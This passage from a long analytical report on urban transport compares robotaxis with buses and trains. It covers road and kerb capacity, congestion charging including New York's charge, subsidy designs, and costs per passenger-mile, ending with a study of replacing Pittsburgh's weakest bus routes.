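Walker assumes that a driverless car is as big as an ordinary one, which some of his readers questioned. A one-seat vehicle could be narrow enough for two to travel side by side in a lane. If each column moved 1,900 vehicles an hour and every vehicle had a rider, the lane would carry 3,800 people an hour, compared with about 2,700 in ordinary cars with 1.4 people each. If the flow quadrupled, the lane would carry 15,200, almost exactly the Orange Line's load. Shorter vehicles would also leave more space between them at low speeds.

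Narrow vehicles are the best answer to the geometry argument if rides are to stay private. But they would need a lane without full-sized cars and lorries, and a city that can clear such a lane could instead use it for buses or a protected bike path. According to NACTO, a protected bike path can carry 7,500 people an hour in both directions combined.

Pooled rides keep the larger vehicle and fill more of its seats. A lane carrying today's 1,900 vehicles an hour would match the Orange Line if every vehicle held eight people. DeGood describes a simulation of Lisbon by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The total distance driven nearly doubled when self-driving cars replaced public transport and most people rode alone. It rose by only 6% when the city kept its public transport and people shared nearly all the car trips.

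DeGood doubted that Americans would share so readily. About 76% of commuters drove to work alone, and 9% carpooled, usually with relatives. The proportion driving alone had not changed in 25 years, even as traffic got much worse. Matching strangers for rides is also harder where people live farther apart. Lisbon has about 17,300 people per square mile, compared with 9,850 in Washington and 3,500 in Houston.

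Pooling therefore works best where a bus would also fill up. Dosztál-Connell agreed that driverless vehicles could move all the people at her London junctions, provided they were about the size of a bus and operated like one. Templeton's vans for 10 to 16 commuters come close to that description. They would save a lot of road space, but they are a form of public transport.

### Kerbs

Cars that get through the junctions also need kerb space to let passengers out. The manual calculates how many buses a stopping place can handle by dividing the time available by the time each bus occupies it, and the same calculation works for robotaxis. If each one takes a minute to pull in, let its passengers out and leave, one space handles 60 cars an hour, or 84 people at 1.4 per car. If 5,000 people arrive in the same few blocks within an hour, their cars need 60 spaces, or about 1,500 feet of kerb at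 25 feet per car.

That assumes a new car arrives the moment a space becomes free. ITDP finds that queues form on busways once vehicles occupy a station more than 40% of the time. If the same limit applied to robotaxis, those 5,000 people would need about 150 spaces, or 0.7 miles of kerb. Cars parked in a row also block one another, so doubling the number of spaces less than doubles the capacity. A long metro train with 24 doors can let off about 12 people a second.

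Cities can partly adapt to limited kerb space. Robotaxis need less downtown parking than private cars, so a city could turn parking spaces into pickup bays. Unlike trains, robotaxis can also spread their stops over many streets. Kerb space therefore limits robotaxis severely at a stadium, a large railway station or a cluster of office towers, but much less elsewhere.

### Where the argument stops applying

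In 2014 Walker conceded that driverless taxis would be more efficient than public transport in low-density outer suburbs, if those suburbs were not growing denser. In 2017 a reader named Alan accused Walker himself of elite projection, arguing that most Americans live where there is room for cars and that people in a few dense cities mistake their own situation for everyone's. Walker replied that many American regions have a core too dense for cars alone, and that many suburbs plan to become denser. But he agreed that anyone who wanted fixed routes in every low-density suburb would be guilty of "urban-elite projection".

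Another reader supported this objection with figures in a comment on Walker's *Should Transit Agencies Panic?* (2018). The reader argued that public transport had only 4% of trips in Austin and 8% in New Orleans, so moving all those trips to cars would hardly strain the roads.

How far that reasoning applies depends on public transport's share of rush-hour travel. If its passengers switched to cars and each used as much road space as today's motorists, traffic would rise by about 4% where the share is 4%, 33% where it is 25%, and 100% where it is 50%. The 33% capacity gain in the Texas estimate would therefore offset the loss of public transport wherever its share is below about 25%. If empty miles doubled the road space each former passenger used, that limit would fall to about 14%. Both limits depend on the assumptions that every car is automated and connected, that streets gain as much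 capacity as freeways, and that cheaper rides do not lead people to travel more.

Some streets can be over capacity even when a city's roads, on average, are not. A resident of Austin pointed out that Guadalupe Street, beside the university, carried about 30,000 vehicles a day, while about 7,000 people a day got on or off buses at its four busiest stops. If each car carried 1.2 people, as he assumed, those passengers made up about a sixth of the people traveling on the street. Without its buses, Guadalupe could have more traffic than it can handle, even though traffic across Austin as a whole would barely change.

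The same discussion also covered Washington, where many passengers left the Metro during its maintenance troubles without bringing the roads to a standstill. The resident of Austin answered that ridership had dropped by only about 10%. If the Metro and buses carried, say, 30% of rush-hour travel, losing a tenth of their passengers to cars would add only about 4% to traffic, while losing all of them would add 43%.

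For a whole city, the argument probably stops applying somewhere between Houston's density of 3,500 people per square mile and Washington's 9,850. There is no exact cutoff, because jobs may cluster even where homes are spread out. Below that range, the argument holds only for certain downtowns, campuses and freeways. For a single route, passenger volume is a better guide than density. The National Academies advise that a separate busway needs at least 1,600 to 2,400 passengers an hour in the busier direction.

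Most American travel is in places where neither condition holds. TRB notes that capacity is usually not a problem for most small and mid-sized public transport systems, where most routes need only one or two buses an hour. One of Walker's readers estimated that about a third of Americans live in neighbourhoods dense enough for regular buses, but a neighbourhood with enough riders to fill a bus can still have room for cars.

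Many cities in Europe and Asia are well above the limit. The Changing Lanes newsletter article *Driving Automation and Transit* predicts that robotaxis will draw many passengers away from public transport in car-oriented North American cities, but not in London, Singapore or Tokyo, where the streets have limited room for cars and trains are already frequent.

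## The case for using each where it works best and charging for road space

Walker accepts robotaxis in spread-out suburbs, and O'Malley accepts trains and buses in central London. A third group builds on that overlap and thinks that if every vehicle were charged for the delay and harm it causes, most travellers would use trains and buses where road space is scarce and cars where it is plentiful. A city would then not need to decide street by street which mode belongs where. The main tool is a congestion charge, a fee for using busy roads based on the delay a vehicle causes to others.

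### How a congestion charge works

The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 for taxing activities that harm bystanders. William Vickrey applied the idea to traffic and proposed a charge for Manhattan in the 1950s, as Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues recount in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (2026).

Suppose 2,000 cars an hour take a road into a city centre, each carrying one person who values time at $20 an hour. The trip takes 10 minutes on an empty road, and each car adds a hundredth of a minute to everyone's trip. With 2,000 cars it takes 30 minutes, which costs each driver $10 in time. (Fuel is left out to keep the sums short.)

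Another driver now decides whether to take a trip worth $12. The trip costs that driver $10, so the driver gains by going. But the extra car also delays 2,000 other people by a hundredth of a minute each, or 20 minutes in all. That time is worth $6.67, so the trip costs society $16.67, more than it is worth. The 2,000 people already on the road ignored the same cost when they set out.

A charge makes drivers take into account the delay they cause others. A charge of $6.67 would be too high, because each car causes less delay when fewer cars are on the road. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 trips are worth between $10 and $13.33, spread evenly, and the rest are worth more. With a charge of $5, those 500 drivers stay away and the trip takes 25 minutes. Each remaining driver spends $8.33 worth of time and pays $5, for a total of $13.33. Each car now delays the others by 15 minutes in total, which is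 worth $5, the same as the charge.

The 1,500 who still drive each save five minutes, worth $1.67, but pay $5, so each is $3.33 worse off. The 500 who stay away lose an average of $1.67 each. Together the two groups lose about $5,830 an hour and the city collects $7,500, a net gain of about $1,670. Everyone who used the road is worse off until the city spends the money on something they value.

The charge also affects which vehicle people choose. For a bus that takes up as much road as two cars, the charge would be $10, or 25 cents for each of 40 passengers. Someone alone in a robotaxi would pay $5, and the charge for an empty robotaxi would be the same because it takes up as much space. At midnight, or on a quiet suburban road, an extra car delays almost nobody, so the charge would be close to zero.

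### Charging robotaxis without favouring private cars

In *Regulating Robotaxis*, the law professors Bryant Walker Smith and Matthew Wansley warn against charging only robotaxis for the congestion they cause, because some passengers will go back to their own cars, which cause congestion too. They would rather governments charge every mode of travel. If that proves impossible, their next choices are, in order, to charge all motor vehicles, all fleets, all self-driving vehicles and, only as a last resort, robotaxis alone.

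San Francisco is near the bottom of that list. It taxes ride-hailing and robotaxi fares at 1.5% for shared rides or electric cars and up to 3.25% for solo rides in petrol cars. That is 27 cents on an $18 fare in an electric robotaxi. Drivers of private cars on the same street pay nothing. The tax depends on the fare rather than the traffic, so a long ride on empty streets can be taxed more than a short one in a jam.

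Walker Smith and Wansley would combine congestion charges in city centres, bottleneck tolls that vary by time of day, and market prices for parking. They rule out charging for every road minute by minute because they doubt that Americans would accept a device that reports their movements to the government. They would also require all robotaxis to run on electricity or another alternative fuel, which would cost the American companies little because their cars are already electric.

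Supporters of road charging think governments should act soon. About 92% of American households have a motor vehicle and might resist new charges on it, whereas only a few companies own robotaxis. Once robotaxis are popular, their passengers will resist as well. Cities learned this with Uber, which changed how people travelled before governments could enforce their rules or write new ones.

A fee per mile is simpler than a congestion charge, but it serves a different purpose. In the Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter*, Awad Abdelhalim of MIT proposes one for robotaxi fleets, which pay no fuel tax and rarely pay for parking. Waymo's cars drove 66.7 million miles in commercial service in California in 2025. Abdelhalim estimates that petrol cars covering a similar distance would have paid about $2.7 million in fuel tax, or 4 cents a mile. A fee at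 that rate would add 16 cents to a four-mile trip, far too little to keep people off crowded streets. Parking for the 3.5 million hours the cars spent waiting between passengers would have cost another $17 million to $27 million, or roughly 25 to 40 cents a mile. A fee of that size would give a company a real reason to cut empty miles.

Road charges would not protect passengers from a company with no competitors. *Regulating Robotaxis* therefore also calls for open entry to the market, a ban on contracts that lock riders in, and a way to compare competing services in one place. Fares should be transparent and not depend on who the rider is. Cities should concentrate their public transport money on busy routes. They could let robotaxis take over some weak routes if people on low incomes get help with the fares.

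### Feeders and payments per trip

*The End of Driving*, a book by Bern Grush, John Niles and the writer of Changing Lanes, gives public agencies a larger role and describes two ways they could use driverless vehicles.

An agency could run its own small driverless shuttles to and from busy stations. Paratransit, the door-to-door service that agencies provide mainly for disabled people, costs about $40 a trip. Changing Lanes estimates that driverless shuttles could provide a comparable service for $15 to $20. That is plausible if drivers account for 60% of the cost, since removing them would leave $16. With three or four people aboard, the cost would fall to between $4 and $7 each. The shuttles could also serve homes up to two kilometres from a station instead of the usual 800 metres, an area about six times as large.

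The shuttles have to stay near the stations because it is easy to group people who are all going to the same station, but not people going anywhere in a city, even without a driver. Changing Lanes predicts that politicians will press for wider service zones as soon as the shuttles become popular, and argues that agencies should refuse.

The alternative is for the city to pay private robotaxi companies for trips that meet a public goal. For example, it could pay $5 for serving an area with poor transport, $3 for a trip between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., $8 for a wheelchair-accessible vehicle and $2 for guaranteeing a pickup within ten minutes. It would charge companies $2 for each excess empty mile. Suppose someone in a low-income neighbourhood with poor transport orders an accessible car at 11 p.m. and pays a $4 fare. The city would add $16, bringing the company's total to $20, half the cost of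 a paratransit trip. Three excess empty miles would reduce that to $14.

Payments like these can subsidise people who do not need help. The company would collect $8 for taking a well-paid resident home to the same neighbourhood at 11 p.m., even if the resident would have made the trip anyway. Walker Smith and Wansley would tie help to income instead. They are wary of subsidies for particular places because cheap rides from the edge of a city encourage people to move farther out. Their approach would target the money better, but it would not by itself persuade a company to buy accessible vehicles or send them out at night.

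### Mixed fleets and Waymo's account

Robotaxi companies may not want to serve everyone at rush hour. In *Of Shared Roadways, Platforms, and Benefits*, a paper for the Eno Center, Truslow and Higgins (2026) argue that robotaxis suit the steady demand that lasts all day, while human drivers should cover the peaks. A robotaxi costs a lot to buy and little to run, so its owner needs to keep it busy. Suppose a robotaxi costs $100,000 and lasts five years, or about $55 a day. At 20 rides a day, less than $3 of each fare goes toward buying the car, but if it works only at rush hour and gives four rides, that share rises to about $14. Someone who already owns a car can drive for a few hours without that expense.

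Truslow and Higgins recommend putting both kinds of car on one app and having cities offer incentives for trips that connect with public transport. Their argument holds only while robotaxis are expensive. Their approach also brings extra cars onto the road when space is scarcest, so a city with mixed fleets would need a congestion charge at least as much as a city with only robotaxis would.

Waymo describes itself as an ally of cities. Fleisher (2026), the company's policy development and research manager, writes in *Waymo Speaks* that Waymo wants fewer empty miles because it pays for every one, whereas a ride-hailing app leaves that cost to its drivers. She wants cities to let robotaxis wait at the kerb between rides, and argues that kerb space is limited by policy rather than physics. University researchers who modelled this waiting at Waymo's request found that it cut empty miles by more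 than 60%.

She is right that a city can choose what its kerbs are for, although it cannot make them longer. Waymo also has less incentive than the public to avoid empty miles, because it pays for the electricity and wear but not for the delay to everyone behind the car. *Regulating Robotaxis* proposes closing that gap through regulation. By the same reasoning, a company whose robotaxis wait at a busy kerb should pay for the space.

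### Designing buses and cars together

In *Integrated Multi-Modal Transit Network Design via Dynamic Line Generation*, Duan, Günlük and Samaranayake (2026) asked how many people one planner could move on a fixed budget by controlling both the buses and the cars. They modelled a morning rush hour from census records of where people live and work within three miles of the centres of Boston, Chicago and Atlanta. Their program generated possible bus lines, then chose which to run and how often. Each passenger could take a bus, a car, or a car to and from one bus, but could not change between buses. Every car carried one passenger, and buses had to come often enough to keep waits short.

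The table gives the share of trips that each system served at the largest budget.

| City | Buses and cars together | Buses only | Cars only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 89% | 63% | 63% |
| Chicago | 87% | 76% | 39% |
| Atlanta | 87% | 48% | 71% |

The combined system served the most people in all three cities. Buses did best in Chicago, where many people make the same trip. In Atlanta, where trips are more scattered, cars alone did better than buses alone. The comparison is somewhat unfair to buses, because the bus-only system could carry only people whose trips began and ended at a stop. In Boston the program included only 100 bus stops, compared with 166 pickup points for cars.

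Duan and colleagues also tested what happens when cars become cheaper, using a version of the data focused on the busiest trips. At the smallest budget in Boston, a 70% cut in the cost of cars raised the share of trips served from 81% to 95%, but it also raised total driving from 24,000 vehicle-miles to 84,000. The planner used the savings to send out far more cars, and nothing in the model discouraged this because its roads never fill up. Cars alone would have driven 155,000 miles, so the buses still saved a lot of road space. In a real city, the extra traffic would slow everyone down, and a planner who ignored it would buy too many car trips.

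Separate organisations usually run the cars and the trains. Li, Zhang and Zardini (2026), in *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems*, modelled Manhattan with a profit-seeking robotaxi company and an agency that sets train frequency. They calculated a plan that would keep the total cost of travel time and operations close to its minimum, then let each organisation depart from it in its own interest. The total cost rose by 6% to 7% when other traffic was light and by 34% when it was heavy. These figures measure the conflict of interests but do not forecast an outcome, because each organisation responded to the ideal plan, not to the other's actual choices.

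In light traffic, the main problem was that the robotaxi company charged too much. In heavy traffic, it carried too many people because it did not pay for the delay its cars caused. The agency also ran too few trains, since extra trains shorten every passenger's wait but bring in few extra fares. A congestion charge would address the delay, but lowering high fares on quiet streets would take competition. The charge would fund more trains only if the city spent the revenue on them.

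Li and colleagues would instead have the city pay both organisations to follow the plan. The robotaxi company would then receive money for not congesting the streets, whereas a congestion charge would make it pay for doing so. The payments also rise steeply as the city's plan gets closer to the best one. In light traffic, the payment for a plan very close to the best was 4.6 times the payment for a plan about 5% worse than the best.

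### New York's congestion charge

New York began charging vehicles to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street on January 5, 2025. London, Milan, Singapore and Stockholm already had such charges, but this was the first in the United States. The charge for a passenger car is $9 a day at peak times and $2.25 overnight. Taxi passengers pay 75 cents a trip instead, and ride-hailing passengers pay $1.50.

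About 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, a fall of 11%, according to the state's announcement, published by the MTA, which runs the subway and buses. That figure depends on an estimate of how many would have entered without the charge. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) reports a further fall since then, with weekday entries 3.4% lower from March to mid-September 2026 than a year earlier.

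Cook and colleagues used Google Maps data to compare New York with other large American cities, and estimate that the charge raised average speeds in the zone by 11%. The gain was 15% in the first four months and 10% after that, probably because some drivers came back when they noticed the roads were clearer. A new road can lose its whole advantage that way, but a charge keeps part of the gain because drivers have to go on paying it.

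Other measures of speed give different results. State figures show speeds in the zone rising 4% in 2025, while the city's figure for yellow taxis fell to 6.5 miles an hour, the lowest in its public records. The state compared speeds before and after the charge began, but Cook and colleagues compared actual speeds with an estimate of what they would have been without it. If both are right, traffic would have slowed by about 6% without the charge. The taxi figure is harder to reconcile with the other two, though it covers only one kind of vehicle.

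Cook and colleagues found little sign that drivers avoided the zone and jammed the streets around it, as many people had expected. Trips that began and ended outside the zone became 0.4% to 1.9% faster, because fewer cars heading for Manhattan shared their roads. Those gains are tiny, but they apply to a huge number of trips for which drivers pay no charge. *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), an earlier version of the study, estimated that drivers as a group gained at least $14.3 million a week before the city spent any of the revenue. This is better than the textbook example above, in which everyone on the road had to pay.

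Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion Pricing and Emergency Medical Service Response*, found that ambulances also benefited, with total travel times falling by 63 to 70 seconds, or 5% to 6%. The charge had no detectable effect on spending in shops and restaurants. The NYC Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026) describes air pollution as steady or slightly lower. Warren (2026), in *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds*, reports that pollution did not rise near the big highways outside the zone, where opponents had expected more traffic. Public transport gained riders, but *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) reports that ridership was already recovering from the pandemic.

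For robotaxis, the most important result may be the change in which vehicles enter the zone. SparkyData found that weekday entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7% between 2025 and 2026, while entries by taxis and ride-hailing cars rose by 2%. Taxis and ride-hailing cars now make up more than a third of entries. A fee of $1.50 a trip is the same however far the car drives inside the zone, and it does not apply to empty miles. If New York charged robotaxis the same way, they could replace many of the private cars that the charge has removed. The number of vehicles entering this part of Manhattan has fallen by about a quarter since the late 1990s, yet taxis there slowed down through the 2010s. A charge designed for robotaxis would need to be based on the time or distance they drive in the zone, with or without a passenger.

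### Politics, fairness and poor bus service

Congestion charges are hard to pass. Congress blocked one plan for Manhattan in 1977, the city withdrew another in 1987, and a third failed in the state legislature in 2008. The governor paused the current one weeks before it was due to start, then revived it at $9 instead of $15. It has since faced nearly a dozen lawsuits, according to 6sqft's *One year of congestion pricing in NYC*. Supporters reply that voters warm to a charge once it is running, and Cook and colleagues cite two studies that found this in New York. Even so, Manhattan's charge began about 70 years after Vickrey proposed one, and robotaxis are spreading much faster than that.

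A flat charge is also harder on people with less money. In the example above, a driver who values time at $60 an hour breaks even on the $5 charge, because the five minutes saved are worth $5. For someone who values time at $10 an hour, they are worth only 83 cents. *Regulating Robotaxis* suggests giving the revenue back to households. If the city shared its $7,500 equally among the original 2,000 drivers, each would get $3.75. Everyone who valued time at $20 an hour would then come out ahead, including those who stopped driving. A driver who valued time at $10 an hour and kept paying the charge would lose about 40 cents.

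The Public Policy Institute (2025) reports that traffic speeds in New York rose most, if anything, in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods. That eases the worry that traffic would be diverted to poor areas, but it does not measure how many poor drivers pay the $9 charge.

Changing Lanes raises the most serious objection for cities with weak public transport. If a city charges robotaxis heavily while its buses stay slow and infrequent, many people will travel less because neither option is good. In the paper's hypothetical example, peak robotaxi fares downtown are $15 to $20, and buses that once came every 10 minutes come every 20. It counts the trips people give up as a loss to society.

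Whether the trips that disappear are a loss depends on the size of the charge. If it matches the delay a car causes, those trips were worth less than the money and time they took from everyone combined, as with the 500 in the example. If a city sets the charge higher to raise money, it will also stop trips that were worth making. Willingness to pay is also an imperfect measure of a trip's worth, since a poor person may give up an important trip over a charge that a rich person wouldn't notice.

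If the city spends the revenue on bus service, the $7,500 in the example would pay for 50 buses at $150 an hour each. Thirteen would be enough to carry the 500 people who stopped driving. Buses on the same road would also take 25 minutes instead of 30, so the same drivers could make up to six trips in the time five used to take.

New York's congestion charge raised about $550 million in its first year. The state says the charge has made $15 billion available for new railcars, better signals and an extension of the Second Avenue Subway. Those projects will take years, but a New Yorker who stops driving into Manhattan can already take the subway. An American city where the bus comes every half hour would need to have extra buses running by the day its charge began.

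## What a passenger-mile costs, and when replacing a bus saves money

A city that replaces a bus route with robotaxis saves money only if the rides cost less than the bus service it stops running. Robotaxi companies publish their fares but not their costs, and outside estimates of the cost per mile range from about $1 to $16. Bus agencies publish their costs, but the cost per passenger depends on how full the bus is, and an agency that cuts a route rarely saves the route's full average cost.

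### The cost of running one car

Waymo's 4,000 cars give about half a million rides a week, or about 18 per car per day. In California, the average ride is 4.25 miles and the cars carry a rider for 52% of their miles, so a typical car drives about 145 miles a day.

Herger estimated that the car and its sensors cost $98,000 to $115,000. The International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives about $70,000, down from more than $100,000 for Waymo's first commercial model, which had 40 sensors. Before interest, a $100,000 car that lasts five years costs $55 a day, or 38 cents for each mile it drives, and a $70,000 car costs 26 cents a mile. Baidu makes its RT6 robotaxi for less than $30,000, according to Kunde (2026), in *Robotaxis*, which works out at 11 cents a mile. Morgan Stanley expects the parts for Chinese robotaxis in general to cost $35,000 to $40,000 per car in 2027, according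 to Chen (2026), in *China’s lower tech costs poised to accelerate global robotaxi market*.

Researchers often take the other costs from a model of robotaxis in San Francisco that Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez published in 2020. Zainal and Harper (2026), in *Will Shared Automated Vehicle Services Fill Transit Service Gaps?*, restate its figures in 2022 dollars. The costs per mile are $1.43 for labour, 15 cents for maintenance, 13 cents for insurance and 8 cents for fuel, or $1.80 in all. The labour cost is for remote supervisors, who each watch 25 cars and step in when one needs help.

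That labour cost looks too high for today's fleets. At 145 miles a day, it comes to $207 per car. With one supervisor on duty around the clock for every 25 cars, at $40 an hour, labour would cost only $38 per car per day, or 26 cents a mile. Nunes and Hernandez may have spread the wages over fewer miles. According to Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (2019), they expected robotaxis to be less busy than carmakers did, and concluded that a robotaxi would cost three times as much per mile as owning an older car. General Motors had suggested that removing the driver would cut the cost of ride-hailing from $3 a mile to about $1.

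Fleets also employ people to clean the cars, recover them when they get stuck and answer passengers' questions (Salvador 2026, *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*). The table below assumes half an hour of cleaning and field work per car per day, also at $40 an hour. It still uses Nunes and Hernandez's figures for energy, insurance and maintenance.

| Part | Cents per vehicle-mile |
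|---|---|
| Vehicle and sensors, at $100,000 | 38 |
| Remote supervisors | 26 |
| Cleaning and field staff | 14 |
| Maintenance | 15 |
| Insurance | 13 |
| Energy | 8 |
| Total | 114 |

Energy is the smallest cost, even though the onboard computers and sensors can draw more than a kilowatt. Over ten hours of driving they use about 10 kilowatt-hours, which at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour adds little more than a cent a mile.

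When riders are aboard for only 52% of the distance, empty miles raise the cost from $1.14 per vehicle-mile to $2.19 per mile with a rider. If those rides carry 1.4 people on average, the cost is $1.56 per passenger-mile.

The cost also depends heavily on how busy the cars are. If each gave half as many rides, the car and its supervisors would cost twice as much per mile, and the total would rise from $1.14 to $1.78. In *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024) drew on observations of working services and interviews with 27 experts, and also found that annual mileage and the share of time in use affect a robotaxi's competitiveness more than anything else. Labour was still a significant cost, especially when each worker looked after only a few cars, but robotaxis cost less to operate than traditional taxis.

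### The cost of running the company

Consultancies' estimates are much higher because they include more than the cars. McKinsey's *Getting on board with shared autonomous mobility* estimates $8.20 per vehicle-mile for an American city with 1,000 vehicles in operation, of which the vehicle accounts for only $1.64. Local operations, such as mapping, charging sites and fleet management, cost $4.14, and company-wide work, such as computing and launch management, costs about $2.40. At that rate, the average Waymo ride in California, including its empty miles, would cost about $67.

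Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger and colleagues (2026), in the Boston Consulting Group article *Here at Last*, put the initial cost at $5 to $10 per kilometre, or $8 to $16 a mile. They estimate that starting a service in a new American city costs $15 million to $30 million. That adds $50,000 to $100,000 per car for the first 300 cars, possibly as much as the car itself, but only $5,000 to $10,000 per car if the cost is spread over 3,000. This is the main reason to expect costs per mile to fall as fleets grow, even if the cars get no cheaper.

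McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group both forecast a steep drop in costs by 2035. McKinsey forecasts $1.30 per vehicle-mile, but its own breakdown implies $1.85, with vehicle and company-wide costs falling by about 85% and local costs by about 70%. Boston Consulting Group forecasts 80 cents per kilometre, or about $1.30 a mile. Its forecast appears to be more optimistic than McKinsey's because it also describes the 80 cents as a fare, which has to cover empty miles too. At today's share of empty miles, a cost of $1.30 per vehicle-mile would require a fare of about $2.50 a mile.

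Hagenmaier and colleagues also say that robotaxis currently cost more to operate than ordinary taxis, the opposite of what Kaplan and colleagues found. Much of the disagreement probably comes from which costs they include. Kaplan and colleagues modelled the vehicles and the workers who keep them running, while the consultancies added the costs of developing the service and setting up in each city. The lower figure is more useful for judging the cost of one more ride in a city that already has a fleet, but a company must eventually recover the higher one or its investors will stop funding it.

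Boston Consulting Group estimates that an operator needs 15,000 to 20,000 vehicles, probably in 10 to 15 cities, to cover its operating costs. It expects reaching that point to take about seven years. Waymo is already in 15 metropolitan areas. If it reaches its reported target of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, its accounts should show whether scale alone is enough to cover operating costs.

### What riders pay

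The best fare comparison comes from Obi, an app that compares ride-hailing prices, which analysed nearly 95,000 rides in and around San Francisco between late November 2025 and January 1, 2026. Waymo's average fare was $19.69, compared with $17.47 for Uber, $15.47 for Lyft and $8.17 for Tesla, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026). Waymo's prices had fallen since June 2025, while Uber's and Lyft's had risen.

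Tesla's low fare is weak evidence of what a driverless ride costs, because its cars still carried a paid safety monitor. Axios thinks the company was probably subsidising rides to win customers, although cars with fewer sensors may also be cheaper to run. Tesla had about 156 cars to Waymo's 1,000, and its passengers waited longer.

Hawkins (2026) reports in *Tesla’s robotaxis are cheaper than Waymo, but the wait times are longer* that Waymo charged an average of $5.72 per kilometre ($9.21 a mile) and Tesla $1.99 ($3.20 a mile). Short rides raise averages like these because they cost more per kilometre. On rides of 4.3 to 9.3 kilometres, Waymo charged $3.67 per kilometre, compared with $3.60 for Uber and $3.14 for Lyft.

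Zoox, a newer service owned by Amazon, has not undercut human drivers either. It planned to start charging for rides in Las Vegas on August 10, 2026, in a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. It said its prices would be similar to the "comfort" tier of other ride-hailing apps, which typically costs 20% to 40% more than a standard ride, according to Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026). The IEA also finds that robotaxi rides cost more than ride-hailing in both the United States and China, though the gap has narrowed. The driver accounts for more than half the cost of an ordinary taxi ride, so robotaxi fares have room to fall.

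Waymo's fares probably cover the cost of running its cars. At $2.19 for each mile with a rider, a 4.25-mile ride costs Waymo about $9.30, which leaves roughly $10 of a $19.69 fare for everything else. Over 26 million rides a year, the remainder would total about $270 million. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo, lost more than seven times that amount in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If a city bought rides at today's fares, investors would therefore be paying part of the cost, and the city could not count on that lasting.

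### What buses and trains cost

Pittsburgh's transport agency spent $23.56 for each mile its buses ran in service in 2022 ($14.64 per kilometre). Zainal and Harper calculated this from the agency's budget and federal data. The cost per passenger-mile is $4.71 with five people aboard on average, $2.36 with ten and $1.18 with twenty. At $1.56 per passenger-mile, the robotaxi in the table above would be cheaper than a bus carrying fewer than about 15 people on average.

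O'Toole's national totals suggest that American public transport cost an average of about $1.14 per passenger-mile in 2015, counting operation and construction. Inflation would raise that to roughly $1.60 today, even before allowing for the passengers that agencies lost in the pandemic. The average combines packed New York subway trains with nearly empty suburban buses, so it is a poor guide to any particular route.

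Buying the vehicles adds little to the cost of a bus service. If a bus costs $700,000 and lasts 500,000 miles, the purchase adds $1.40 a mile to a running cost of $23.56. Building a new metro can add much more. Suppose a tunnel costs $500 million a mile, and interest and wear come to 5% of that a year, or $25 million. If 30,000 people a day travel along it, construction alone costs $2.28 per passenger-mile, more than the robotaxi's entire running cost. With 300,000 people a day, that falls to 23 cents.

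A metro can therefore cost far less than robotaxis if it is busy, or far more if it is new and has few passengers. If the city already owns the metro, only the cost of trains, staff and upkeep counts in the comparison.

### Replacing Pittsburgh's weakest buses

Zainal and Harper, engineers at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated what would happen if robotaxis replaced Pittsburgh's least efficient buses on weekdays outside rush hour (6 to 9 a.m. and 3 to 6 p.m.). They ranked 96 routes by operating cost per passenger, using a year of boarding records from 2022, and modelled replacing either the worst nine or the worst 41. They chose 41 because the transit agency, facing a 35% budget cut, had proposed eliminating that many routes in 2025.

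On the worst nine routes, each off-peak passenger cost an average of $64.18. The average was $40.84 on the worst 41 and $9.94 on the best 27. The weakest routes were long, averaging 30 kilometres, and more than 11% of their off-peak trips carried no passengers.

In the model, each bus passenger gets a separate car from one bus stop to another. Pittsburgh's passengers scan their cards only when they board, so nobody knows exactly how far they ride. The researchers drew distances at random from a curve based on a 2018 survey of commuters and shortened any that ran past the end of the route. The average was about 9.5 kilometres, or 6 miles. They priced the cars at $1.117 per kilometre, the Nunes and Hernandez figure, and added federal estimates of the cost of congestion and pollution. By those estimates, a bus causes 2.5 times as much congestion per kilometre as a car.

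| Over one year | 9 routes | 41 routes |
|---|---|---|
| Bus trips removed | 10,700 | 150,000 |
| Car trips added | 79,400 | 1.79 million |
| Bus distance removed | 324,000 km | 4.05 million km |
| Car distance added | 762,000 km | 16.9 million km |
| Bus operating cost saved | $4.74 million | $59.28 million |
| Car operating cost | $0.99 million | $22.40 million |
| Change in congestion and pollution | $5,000 better | $623,000 worse |
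| Net benefit | $3.75 million | $36.3 million |

Nearly all the benefit comes from saving labour. The nine-route plan reduces congestion very slightly because its cars drive only 2.35 times as far as the buses did, just under the 2.5 times at which cars and buses would cause equal congestion. With 41 routes, the cars drive 4.2 times as far and congestion gets worse, but the added congestion costs little compared with the saving on buses.

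The larger plan requires about 6,900 car trips on an average weekday, which would take about 380 cars at Waymo's 18 rides per car per day. According to Hagenmaier and colleagues, operators typically add 250 to 300 cars a year in a city. At that rate, Pittsburgh would need more than a year to make the change.

### How much of the saving survives

The cars' total operating costs do not match the price of $1.117 per kilometre that the researchers say they used. Dividing those totals by the distance driven gives about $1.31 per kilometre for nine routes and slightly more for 41. If $1.117 is correct, the 41-route plan's benefit should be about $40 million, so the reported totals understate the case for replacing buses.

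Leaving out empty miles has a much larger effect in the other direction. The model counts only the distance each passenger travels, as though every car were already waiting at the right stop. If riders were aboard for 54% of the cars' miles, close to Waymo's share in California state data, the $36.3 million would fall to about $16 million, or to about $14 million at the latest quarter's 52%. With nine routes the benefit would still be $2.8 million, but congestion would get worse instead of better.

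Robotaxis in Pittsburgh's suburbs could easily drive more empty miles than those in San Francisco or Los Angeles. McKinsey's *The road to affordable autonomous mobility* explains that cars in less densely populated areas drive farther between passengers, so the fleet has to charge more for each mile with a rider. It estimated the cost per mile could differ by about 50% between Philadelphia and car-dependent Indianapolis. The buses with the fewest passengers often run in these less dense areas, where robotaxis are most expensive.

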